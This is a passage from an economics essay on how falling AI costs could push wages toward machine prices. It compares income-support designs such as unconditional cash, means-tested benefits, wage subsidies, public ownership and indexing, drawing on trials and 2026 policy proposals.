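| Purpose in life | +0.25 | About +0.3 |
| General life satisfaction | +0.35 | About +0.3 |
| Satisfaction with work | +0.14 | +0.22 |
| Satisfaction with income | +0.55 | +0.13 |

Recipients were less pleased with their income once the money stopped, but the other gains lasted. They had saved more than a third of the payments, which may have helped. They also spent more time with friends.

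Recipients felt more autonomous as well, by 0.32 standard deviations. Yet they were no more willing than the control group to quit over a pay cut, and they looked for other jobs less. Perhaps being able to leave made them feel freer even though they stayed. The gain in satisfaction with work was close to zero for the first 18 months and then rose to about 0.24. Recipients were no more likely to have changed employers, so many of them must have felt better about a job they already had. The surveys don't show whether their bosses treated them any differently.

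The result for purpose is weaker than the result for mental health. Slightly more than half of the gap in purpose arose because the control group's scores fell, and the estimate is less certain without an adjustment for initial differences between the groups. The control group's mental health hardly changed, so disappointment at missing out on the money cannot explain the gap in mental health. All the measures are self-reported. The researchers had planned to measure a stress hormone in hair, but too few people provided samples.

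About 94% of participants had jobs when the trial began, and recipients were as likely as the control group to stay in work. The results therefore suggest that cash improves the lives of people who have jobs, but they offer little evidence on whether it could make up for losing one.

### Why the American results differ

The OpenResearch trial paid a similar amount for the same length of time and found no such gains. According to Bohmann and colleagues, Miller and colleagues could rule out a mental health improvement larger than 0.028 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for the German effect is 0.16 to 0.45, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Other recent trials in the United States and Canada also found no lasting improvement in mental health.

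Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that their recipients lived alone and controlled all the money. The average American household in the trial had three members, so a shared payment of $1,000 came to about $333 each. If this is right, a basic income paid to every adult should do more for wellbeing than the American pilots did. But the American participants were also poorer and more often jobless, and they lacked Germany's nearly universal health insurance. Nobody varied these conditions separately, so we can't tell from the two trials which one mattered.

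The researchers also suggest that American recipients lost some of the benefits of having a job, since their employment fell by about 4 percentage points. This can explain very little. Even if each person who stopped working lost a full standard deviation of mental health, the average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations.

Regular payments may also do more good than a single large sum. Swedish lottery prizes of $100,000 or more did not improve winners' mental health, and each $100,000 raised their long-run life satisfaction by only 0.034 standard deviations. The German recipients got €43,200 in regular payments, and their life satisfaction rose about ten times as much.

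### Stigma and official checks

Support that depends on need or on looking for work requires officials to check people's lives, which can include what a claimant earns, whether a partner has moved in, and how many jobs the person applied for last week. Autonomy's *Reflections on 'The Future of Work, Technology and Basic Income'* describes a claimant who has to attend back-to-work programs under threat of sanctions, finally finds a job, and then comes under a boss's control. The checks can mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong, as they did under Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement.

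Van Parijs and Vanderborght argue that some people who qualify for targeted support never claim it, out of ignorance, shyness or shame. If everyone receives the same payment, claiming it doesn't mark anyone as poor, and officials have no reason to ask who lives with whom. The argument is plausible, but they give no measurements of how much shame a universal payment would remove.

The clearest evidence of stigma is about being out of work, whatever support a person receives. A German study followed unemployed people as they reached retirement age and officially became pensioners. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but their life satisfaction rose significantly. Chan and colleagues attribute this to a social norm that people of working age should have a job, which no longer applies to pensioners. Relief from having to look for work and answer to officials might also explain part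 of the gain. The norm seems to matter, though, because unemployment lowers wellbeing more in countries where people feel a stronger duty to work.

A basic income would end eligibility checks, but neighbors would still know who had a job. In the OpenResearch trial, the payments seem to have made recipients think less well of people without work. British research finds that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, or many people of the same sex in their region, are also out of work. If AI displaced only some workers, the norm that people should work would probably survive, and the displaced workers would face more stigma than if most people had stopped working.

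## Which designs hold up as machine costs fall

Cheaper machines change how much each kind of support is worth to the person who gets it. Consider again the person whose 40-hour job costs them $200 a week and who can claim $300 of public support. Suppose employers compete for workers until the wage equals the machine cost ceiling, and the ceiling falls from $15 an hour to $9 and then to $4. The job then pays $600, $360 or $160 a week, and the person takes it only if working leaves them better off than staying at home. The table shows what they have each week after subtracting the cost of working, ignoring income effects.

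| Design | Wage of $15 | Wage of $9 | Wage of $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cash | $700 | $460 | $300, not working |
| Support that shrinks by 50 cents per dollar earned | $400 | $300, not working | $300, not working |
| Support that ends if they take a job | $400 | $300, not working | $300, not working |
| Support that ends if they take or refuse a job | $400 | $160 | $0, not working |
| Support only for people in work | $700 | $460 | $260 |
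| Guaranteed public job at $12 | $400, in a private job | $280 | $280 |

At $15 an hour, the person works under every design. They earn $600 a week, or $400 after the cost of working, and unconditional cash or a wage subsidy adds $300 to that. Support that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned adds nothing, because the reduction on $600 is the full $300.

At $9 an hour, the job leaves $160 after costs. Someone with unconditional cash adds this to their $300. With 50% withdrawal, they would keep $120 of support and have $280 in total, $20 less than if they stayed home. If taking the job ended the support, they would have $140 less than at home. Someone who loses the support whether or not they work takes the job, because $160 is better than nothing. No private employer will match the guaranteed job's $12, since a machine costs $9, so someone offered the guaranteed job takes it and has $280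 after costs.

At $4 the job pays $160 and costs the person $200. Someone with unconditional cash would have $260 if they worked and $300 if they didn't, so they stay at home. Someone with a wage subsidy gets the $300 only if they work, so they take the job and end up with $260, which is $40 less than the cash recipient, although the government pays $300 to each. The employer doesn't gain either, because a machine would have done the same work for the same $160. If the legal minimum wage were above $4, nobody would hire the subsidized person, and they would have nothing.

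The table makes the wage subsidy look better than it is because it assumes that employers pay the full ceiling. If workers instead bargain for pay and get 30% of the gains, then at a $9 ceiling the person with unconditional cash earns $6.20 an hour and has a total of $348 a week. The subsidized person will accept almost any wage, so they earn 95 cents an hour and have $138 a week.

### What each design costs the public

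| Design | Wage of $15 | Wage of $9 | Wage of $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cash | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Support that shrinks by 50 cents per dollar earned | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Support that ends if they take a job | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Support that ends if they take or refuse a job | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Support only for people in work | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Guaranteed public job at $12 | $0 | $480, or $120 after the value of the work | $480, or $320 after the value of the work |

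The figures for the guaranteed job assume that the public work is worth what a machine would charge to do it.

At a wage of $15, unconditional cash costs $300 more than support that shrinks with earnings, and the money goes to someone who would have had $400 without it. At $9 the two cost the same, and the cash leaves the person $160 better off because they still work. Targeting support at people with low earnings therefore stops saving money as wages fall. Korinek and Juelfs reach a similar conclusion for a whole population. If machines make most people poor, targeting excludes few people, and officials would have to check income from capital, which is much harder to measure than wages.

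A government could make this change gradually by lowering the withdrawal rate. At 25% instead of 50%, the person would work at $9, have $370 a week, and cost the public $210. At $15 they would have $550 and cost the public $150.

At $4, the work requirement is the cheapest design because the person refuses a job that isn't worth taking and so receives no support.

### The case for phasing out work

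When the machine costs $9 an hour, a week of the person's work saves $360 and costs them $200, so it is worth doing. When the machine costs $4, the week saves only $160. The work stops being worthwhile when the machine's cost drops below $5 an hour, which is also when someone with unconditional cash stops working. People whose support shrinks as they earn more stop at $10, while their work is still worthwhile. A wage subsidy keeps people working after it no longer is.

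Korinek and Juelfs develop this idea into an argument for phasing out work. They imagine a planner who can assign work and income to everyone, and who counts each person's wellbeing equally. An extra dollar matters less to people who have more, so the planner gives everyone the same income. The planner does not divide work equally, because some people produce more in an hour than others, while an hour of free time is worth the same to everyone. A person should do no work if an hour of it produces less than

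v′(1) ÷ u′(c − c₀)

where v′(1) is the value of the first hour of free time they give up, u′ is the value of an extra dollar, c is their income and c₀ is the cost of subsistence.

Suppose the value of an extra dollar halves whenever income above subsistence doubles. If people have $300 a week above subsistence and the cutoff below which they should stop working is $5 an hour, then the cutoff rises to $20 once machines have raised that $300 to $1,200. Someone whose work is worth $15 an hour should then stop, even though they produce as much as before. The people who produce least stop first, and if machines produce enough, everyone stops.

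Korinek and Juelfs then allow for people who like their jobs. Someone who gets enough structure, company or purpose from work should continue even if they produce nothing of value. The first to stop should therefore be people who produce little and don't enjoy their work. Korinek and Juelfs think this group could be large, since Gallup reports that about 65% of American employees are not engaged at work. This is weak evidence, because employees who aren't engaged may still value the routine and their colleagues' company. But in an experiment in a refugee camp, two-thirds of people with jobs were willing to work without pay for a time, though they probably had few other ways to spend their days.

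Unconditional cash lets people sort themselves in roughly this order without a planner. At $4 an hour, a person who needs at least $200 to make a week of work worthwhile stays home. Someone who needs only $100 keeps working and has $360 for the week, including the cash payment.

The planner is an idealization, as Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge. No government knows how productive each person could be or how much they like their job. Productive people would also have a reason to hide their ability, because the planner would have them work longer than others for the same income.

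Work can also have benefits that people ignore when deciding whether to take a job. It may create friendships among coworkers and keep a country politically stable, and some people may underestimate how much a daily routine helps them. In the example, the subsidy at $4 would be justified if the job brought at least $40 a week in such benefits. Korinek and Juelfs accept the logic but doubt that people could agree on the amount. Work also does harm that people ignore, such as traffic and competition for status. Korinek and Juelfs expect societies to find better ways to provide the benefits, though this could take a generation. In the meantime, they would support jobs for people who want them. One option is to make companies hire a certain number of people per million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. Companies would then have a reason to make the jobs enjoyable enough that people want them.

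A simpler way to reduce work is to let people retire earlier. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that if AI permanently reduced the number of jobs, the United States could lower the age for full public pensions from 67 and encourage shorter working weeks. A lower pension age would select who stops working by age, not by how productive they are or how much they like their work. It would help displaced workers only if they could do the jobs that retirees left.

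### Paying for support when wages shrink

A payment of $300 a week comes to $15,600 a year. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest on the debt.

Faster growth would help to pay for this, but the amount depends on who receives the income. Dynan and colleagues compare four scenarios for the next 30 years. In one, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and the gains go to the richest fifth of people as both wages and capital income. Federal debt is then lower than official projections by 49% of GDP. In another, AI adds a full percentage point a year, 6% fewer people work, and all the gains go to owners of capital. Debt is again lower by 49% of GDP, despite the faster productivity growth. If part of those gains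 had gone to wages, debt would have been lower by 94% of GDP.

The difference arises because the United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15% of the new capital income, compared with 25.9% of the richest fifth's total income. New investments face a rate of about 10%, and owners pay no capital gains tax until they sell. The 15% figure is rough and includes a guess about evasion.

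Taxing the remaining wages more heavily would undermine the main advantage of unconditional cash. With a 50% tax on wages, the person in the example would stay home rather than work for $9, just as they do with 50% benefit withdrawal. Unconditional cash keeps people in worthwhile jobs only if most of the money comes from sources other than wage taxes.

Higher taxes on profits and capital gains are the most obvious alternative, but they discourage investment, and companies can move to countries with lower rates. Korinek and Lockwood have proposed funding a basic income with consumption taxes, according to Dynan and colleagues. These would tax existing fortunes when their owners spend them. A version that exempts moderate spending would fall mainly on the rich.

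Other proposals tax AI directly. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for a charge on each use of an AI model, collected at the point of sale. This would also raise the machine cost ceiling, though perhaps not by much. In the earlier example of an AI agent doing eight hours of office work, the computing cost $5 per successful result, including failed attempts. A 20% tax on that computing would raise $1 and add about 12 cents to the hourly ceiling. A 15% payroll tax on an employee who did the same work at $30 an hour would raise $36. When computing is this cheap, most of the savings from replacing the employee become profits or lower prices, and a token tax captures little of them.

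### Public ownership

A government can also own part of the companies that gain from AI. Sam Altman proposed in 2021 that large corporations give shares to a public fund, which would pay every citizen a yearly dividend. Korinek and Juelfs favor this idea because it spreads the risks of new technology as well as the gains, much as insurance against losing a livelihood to a machine would if people could buy it.

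Dynan and colleagues see some advantages in public ownership of company shares over a tax. A company that moves its profits abroad to avoid tax still wants to pay its shareholders, and the public would be one of them. People may also regard a dividend as income they have a right to. But the government would have to decide how to acquire the shares. Buying them with borrowed money makes a profit only if the shares earn more than the interest on the debt. If only AI companies had to hand over shares, someone would have to define an AI company. Many of the gains may also go to private companies, and investments in those are riskier and harder to manage.

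With a 5% return, the fund would need about $100 trillion of assets to pay out $5 trillion a year. In an individual account, a deposit of $1,000 at birth that grew by 5% a year would be worth about $2,400 at 18 and could pay out $120 a year. To receive $15,000 a year, a person would need $300,000.

### Whether payments follow prices or output

A payment that keeps up with prices always buys the same amount of goods, but it shrinks relative to what other people have. If output per person grows by 3% a year for 30 years, a $300 payment that follows prices still buys $300 worth of goods at today's prices, while one that follows output per person buys $728 worth.

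Korinek and Juelfs propose starting with a small basic income and raising it in line with the part of national income that does not come from work. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to workers. Output then doubles while the workers' share drops to 30%. Workers still receive 60 units in total, but all other income rises from 40 units to 140. With no inflation and the same number of people, a weekly payment of $100 would change as follows:

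| What the payment follows | New weekly payment |
|---|---|
| Prices | $100 |
| Total wages | $100 |
| Total output | $200 |
| Income from sources other than work | $350 |

If a government funded the last version with a tax on income other than wages, the payment would grow with that income, and the tax rate would never have to change. The payment would also start growing before people agreed on how serious the problem was. But profits can fall sharply in a recession, so the government would need a reserve fund to keep the payment steady.

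The choice of index already has large effects on existing programs. In the United States, a new retiree's starting pension follows wages, but then rises only with prices. In the mildest of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, where everyone's income grows at the same rate, faster growth reduces federal debt by 39% of GDP. About 30 points of that reduction occur because spending on benefits and public services grows more slowly than the economy. If voters insisted that this spending keep up, as they generally have in the past, most of the reduction would disappear.

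### What people proposed in 2026

Most of the 2026 proposals start with help for people who lose a job and leave basic income and public ownership for later. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI system Claude, published a framework in June that ties policy to the unemployment rate. At about 5% unemployment, it favors investment accounts for all Americans, training grants, tax credits for companies that retain staff, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. At about 10%, it adds longer unemployment insurance, monthly payments for displaced people whose benefits have run out, and rules to slow layoffs. If unemployment rises above historical peaks, it would move benefits toward a common floor for everyone instead of basing them on each person's old pay. It lists a basic income, public wealth funds and taxes on AI use as options for this last stage but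 endorses none of them.

Wage insurance shows how early measures can become a problem later. A lapsed American program for workers displaced by trade paid those over 50 half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Suppose the person in the example used to earn $25 an hour and loses their $300 of support if they take a job. Wage insurance would lower the least they would accept from $12.50 an hour to nothing. This is useful when a decent job is available nearby, and American research found that people returned to work sooner. The Canadian and German results that Anthropic cites are less encouraging. If wages were falling toward $4, the insurance would draw people into work that was worth less than what they gave up to do it, as a wage subsidy does. Anthropic accepts that measures like this could strengthen the link between income and jobs when governments need to loosen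 it, and expects to phase some of them out. By then, though, the people and companies that receive the money would have a reason to defend it.

The unemployment rate may also be a poor trigger. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models how the economy changes as AI agents get better at individual skills and at working together. Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, summarizes one result by saying that AI affects wages before it affects employment. This agrees with the American data, in which pay fell in occupations exposed to AI but employment did not fall. In the table, someone under a work requirement loses $240 a week when the wage falls from $15 to $9, but the unemployment rate does not change because they still have a job. Anthropic suggests also watching wages and labor's share of national income, but still uses unemployment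 as the main signal.

Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small versions of several policies now, such as wage insurance with training and public purchases of shares, so that the government could expand them quickly. Congress could also write triggers into law, for example to start buying shares once capital's part of national income passed a set level. Their main argument against waiting is that much of the policy debate over the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s came after the damage to workers and towns was entrenched. They do not estimate what the early programs would cost if AI turned out to be less disruptive. None of their four scenarios covers the case that matters most here, in which pay falls toward the cost of a machine. Even in the harshest one, people who keep their jobs are no worse off.

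Google DeepMind has published two reviews titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. One, an essay by Jacobs and Imas (2026) for the company's DeepMind Institute, judges eleven policies by how they affect people's welfare and power over their own lives, how feasible they are, and how well they would last if AI developed differently than expected. The other, a research paper, covers 24 policies and recommends a gradual strategy built around a negative income tax, with government support for selected industries. The scores come from an automated multi-agent system, so they are judgments about the policies, not evidence of their effects.

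The tables support part of that recommendation. At a 50% withdrawal rate, a negative income tax costs nothing for this person while wages are $15, and it starts paying as soon as wages fall, without a new law or a decision about whether AI caused the drop. But when wages are between $5 and $10 an hour, it leads people to leave jobs worth doing. A lower withdrawal rate would narrow that range but cost more.

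The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today. That is a good reason to improve unemployment insurance, which people need whatever AI does, but a weaker reason to choose now between a basic income and a public fund, because the right choice depends on how far wages fall.

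Public opinion could also limit what governments do. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a future in which machines did almost all paid work. As a way to provide income, 39% preferred a guaranteed public job and 31% a universal monthly payment. At $4 an hour in the example, the guaranteed job leaves the person slightly worse off than cash and costs the public slightly more, though people who value having a job might still prefer it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 policies and warns that some of those large enough to match the problem will struggle to win support.

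### Who could cut the payment later

Workers can defend their income by threatening to stop work, but that threat is weak once the wage equals the cost of a machine, because the employer can buy machines for the same money and faces only the trouble of switching. This is as true at $15 an hour as at $4. But if the government ended the unconditional payment, a person would still have $400 a week at $15, and nothing at $4.

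In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Epoch AI, 2026), Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income. Charity from the owners gives none. Under a basic income, people's only control is voting for governments that tax and regulate companies. With a public wealth fund, the state also has a shareholder's rights and receives dividends wherever a company moves. If people own shares directly, the dividends reach them without passing through the state. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a device that can shut down some of the machines, much like a strike. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be dangerous.

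Democracy and the welfare state may have grown because elites needed workers. Industry brought workers together in cities and gave employers a reason to want them educated, which made it easier for workers to organize and strike. If machines replace workers, the people who own the machines may have less reason to share power, and this ranking reflects that worry.

Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Nearly every rich country already pays large sums to old or disabled people, although few employers depend on their work. Bruenig (2026) makes a broader version of the same point in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*. At any given time most Americans have no job, because they are children, retired or caring for someone. Countries already know how to support them, and technology that raises output should make this easier.

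These examples are reassuring, but they may not carry over. Dynan and colleagues attribute the political strength of American pensions to the belief that retired people earned them by working and paying in. Most voters also expect to be old one day. Someone who had never had a job could not claim to have earned their payment that way. Countries that support people without jobs today also still rely on the taxes and cooperation of people who have them. But a basic income would go to every voter, so cutting it would make almost everybody poorer at once.

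Governments can also let a payment shrink relative to incomes without voting to cut it. If the payment rises only with prices while the economy grows quickly, it falls further behind average income every year. If it were tied to output or capital income instead, politicians would have to make a visible decision to hold it down.

Dynan and colleagues expect public ownership to last longer than a tax, because a narrow majority in Congress can change a tax rate, while selling the public's shares would meet more legal and political resistance. But a government could keep all its shares and still stop paying the income to residents. Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend, while Norway's pays for public services. Shares in individual accounts are harder to redirect, but people could sell them, invest badly or fall into debt. Rules against selling would prevent this but leave people with less control.

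People could buy shares with a basic income if they wanted the security. Trammell and Ho give some reasons a government might not leave it to them. Many people might save too little, small investors may have no access to private companies, and widespread ownership could protect everyone, including people who own no shares, from a few very rich people.

If most new income goes to owners of capital, they may gain more power to block reform. Waiting until that shift is certain could make it impossible to tax them or to acquire a share of what they own. In a January 2026 essay that Dynan and colleagues quote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version of progressive taxation, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob." His warning assumes that the public would still have the power to impose such a tax.

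People in countries without large AI companies would have even less power. They could lose their wages to machines and have no vote in the countries where the profits arise. Korinek and Juelfs argue that a truly universal basic income would include them. They calculate that $100 a year for everyone in the world would cost $790 billion, about what the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. No institution can raise that much money across borders, so Korinek and Juelfs look to charity and foreign aid. A government could also buy shares in foreign AI companies and collect the dividends, but the poorest countries have the least money to invest.
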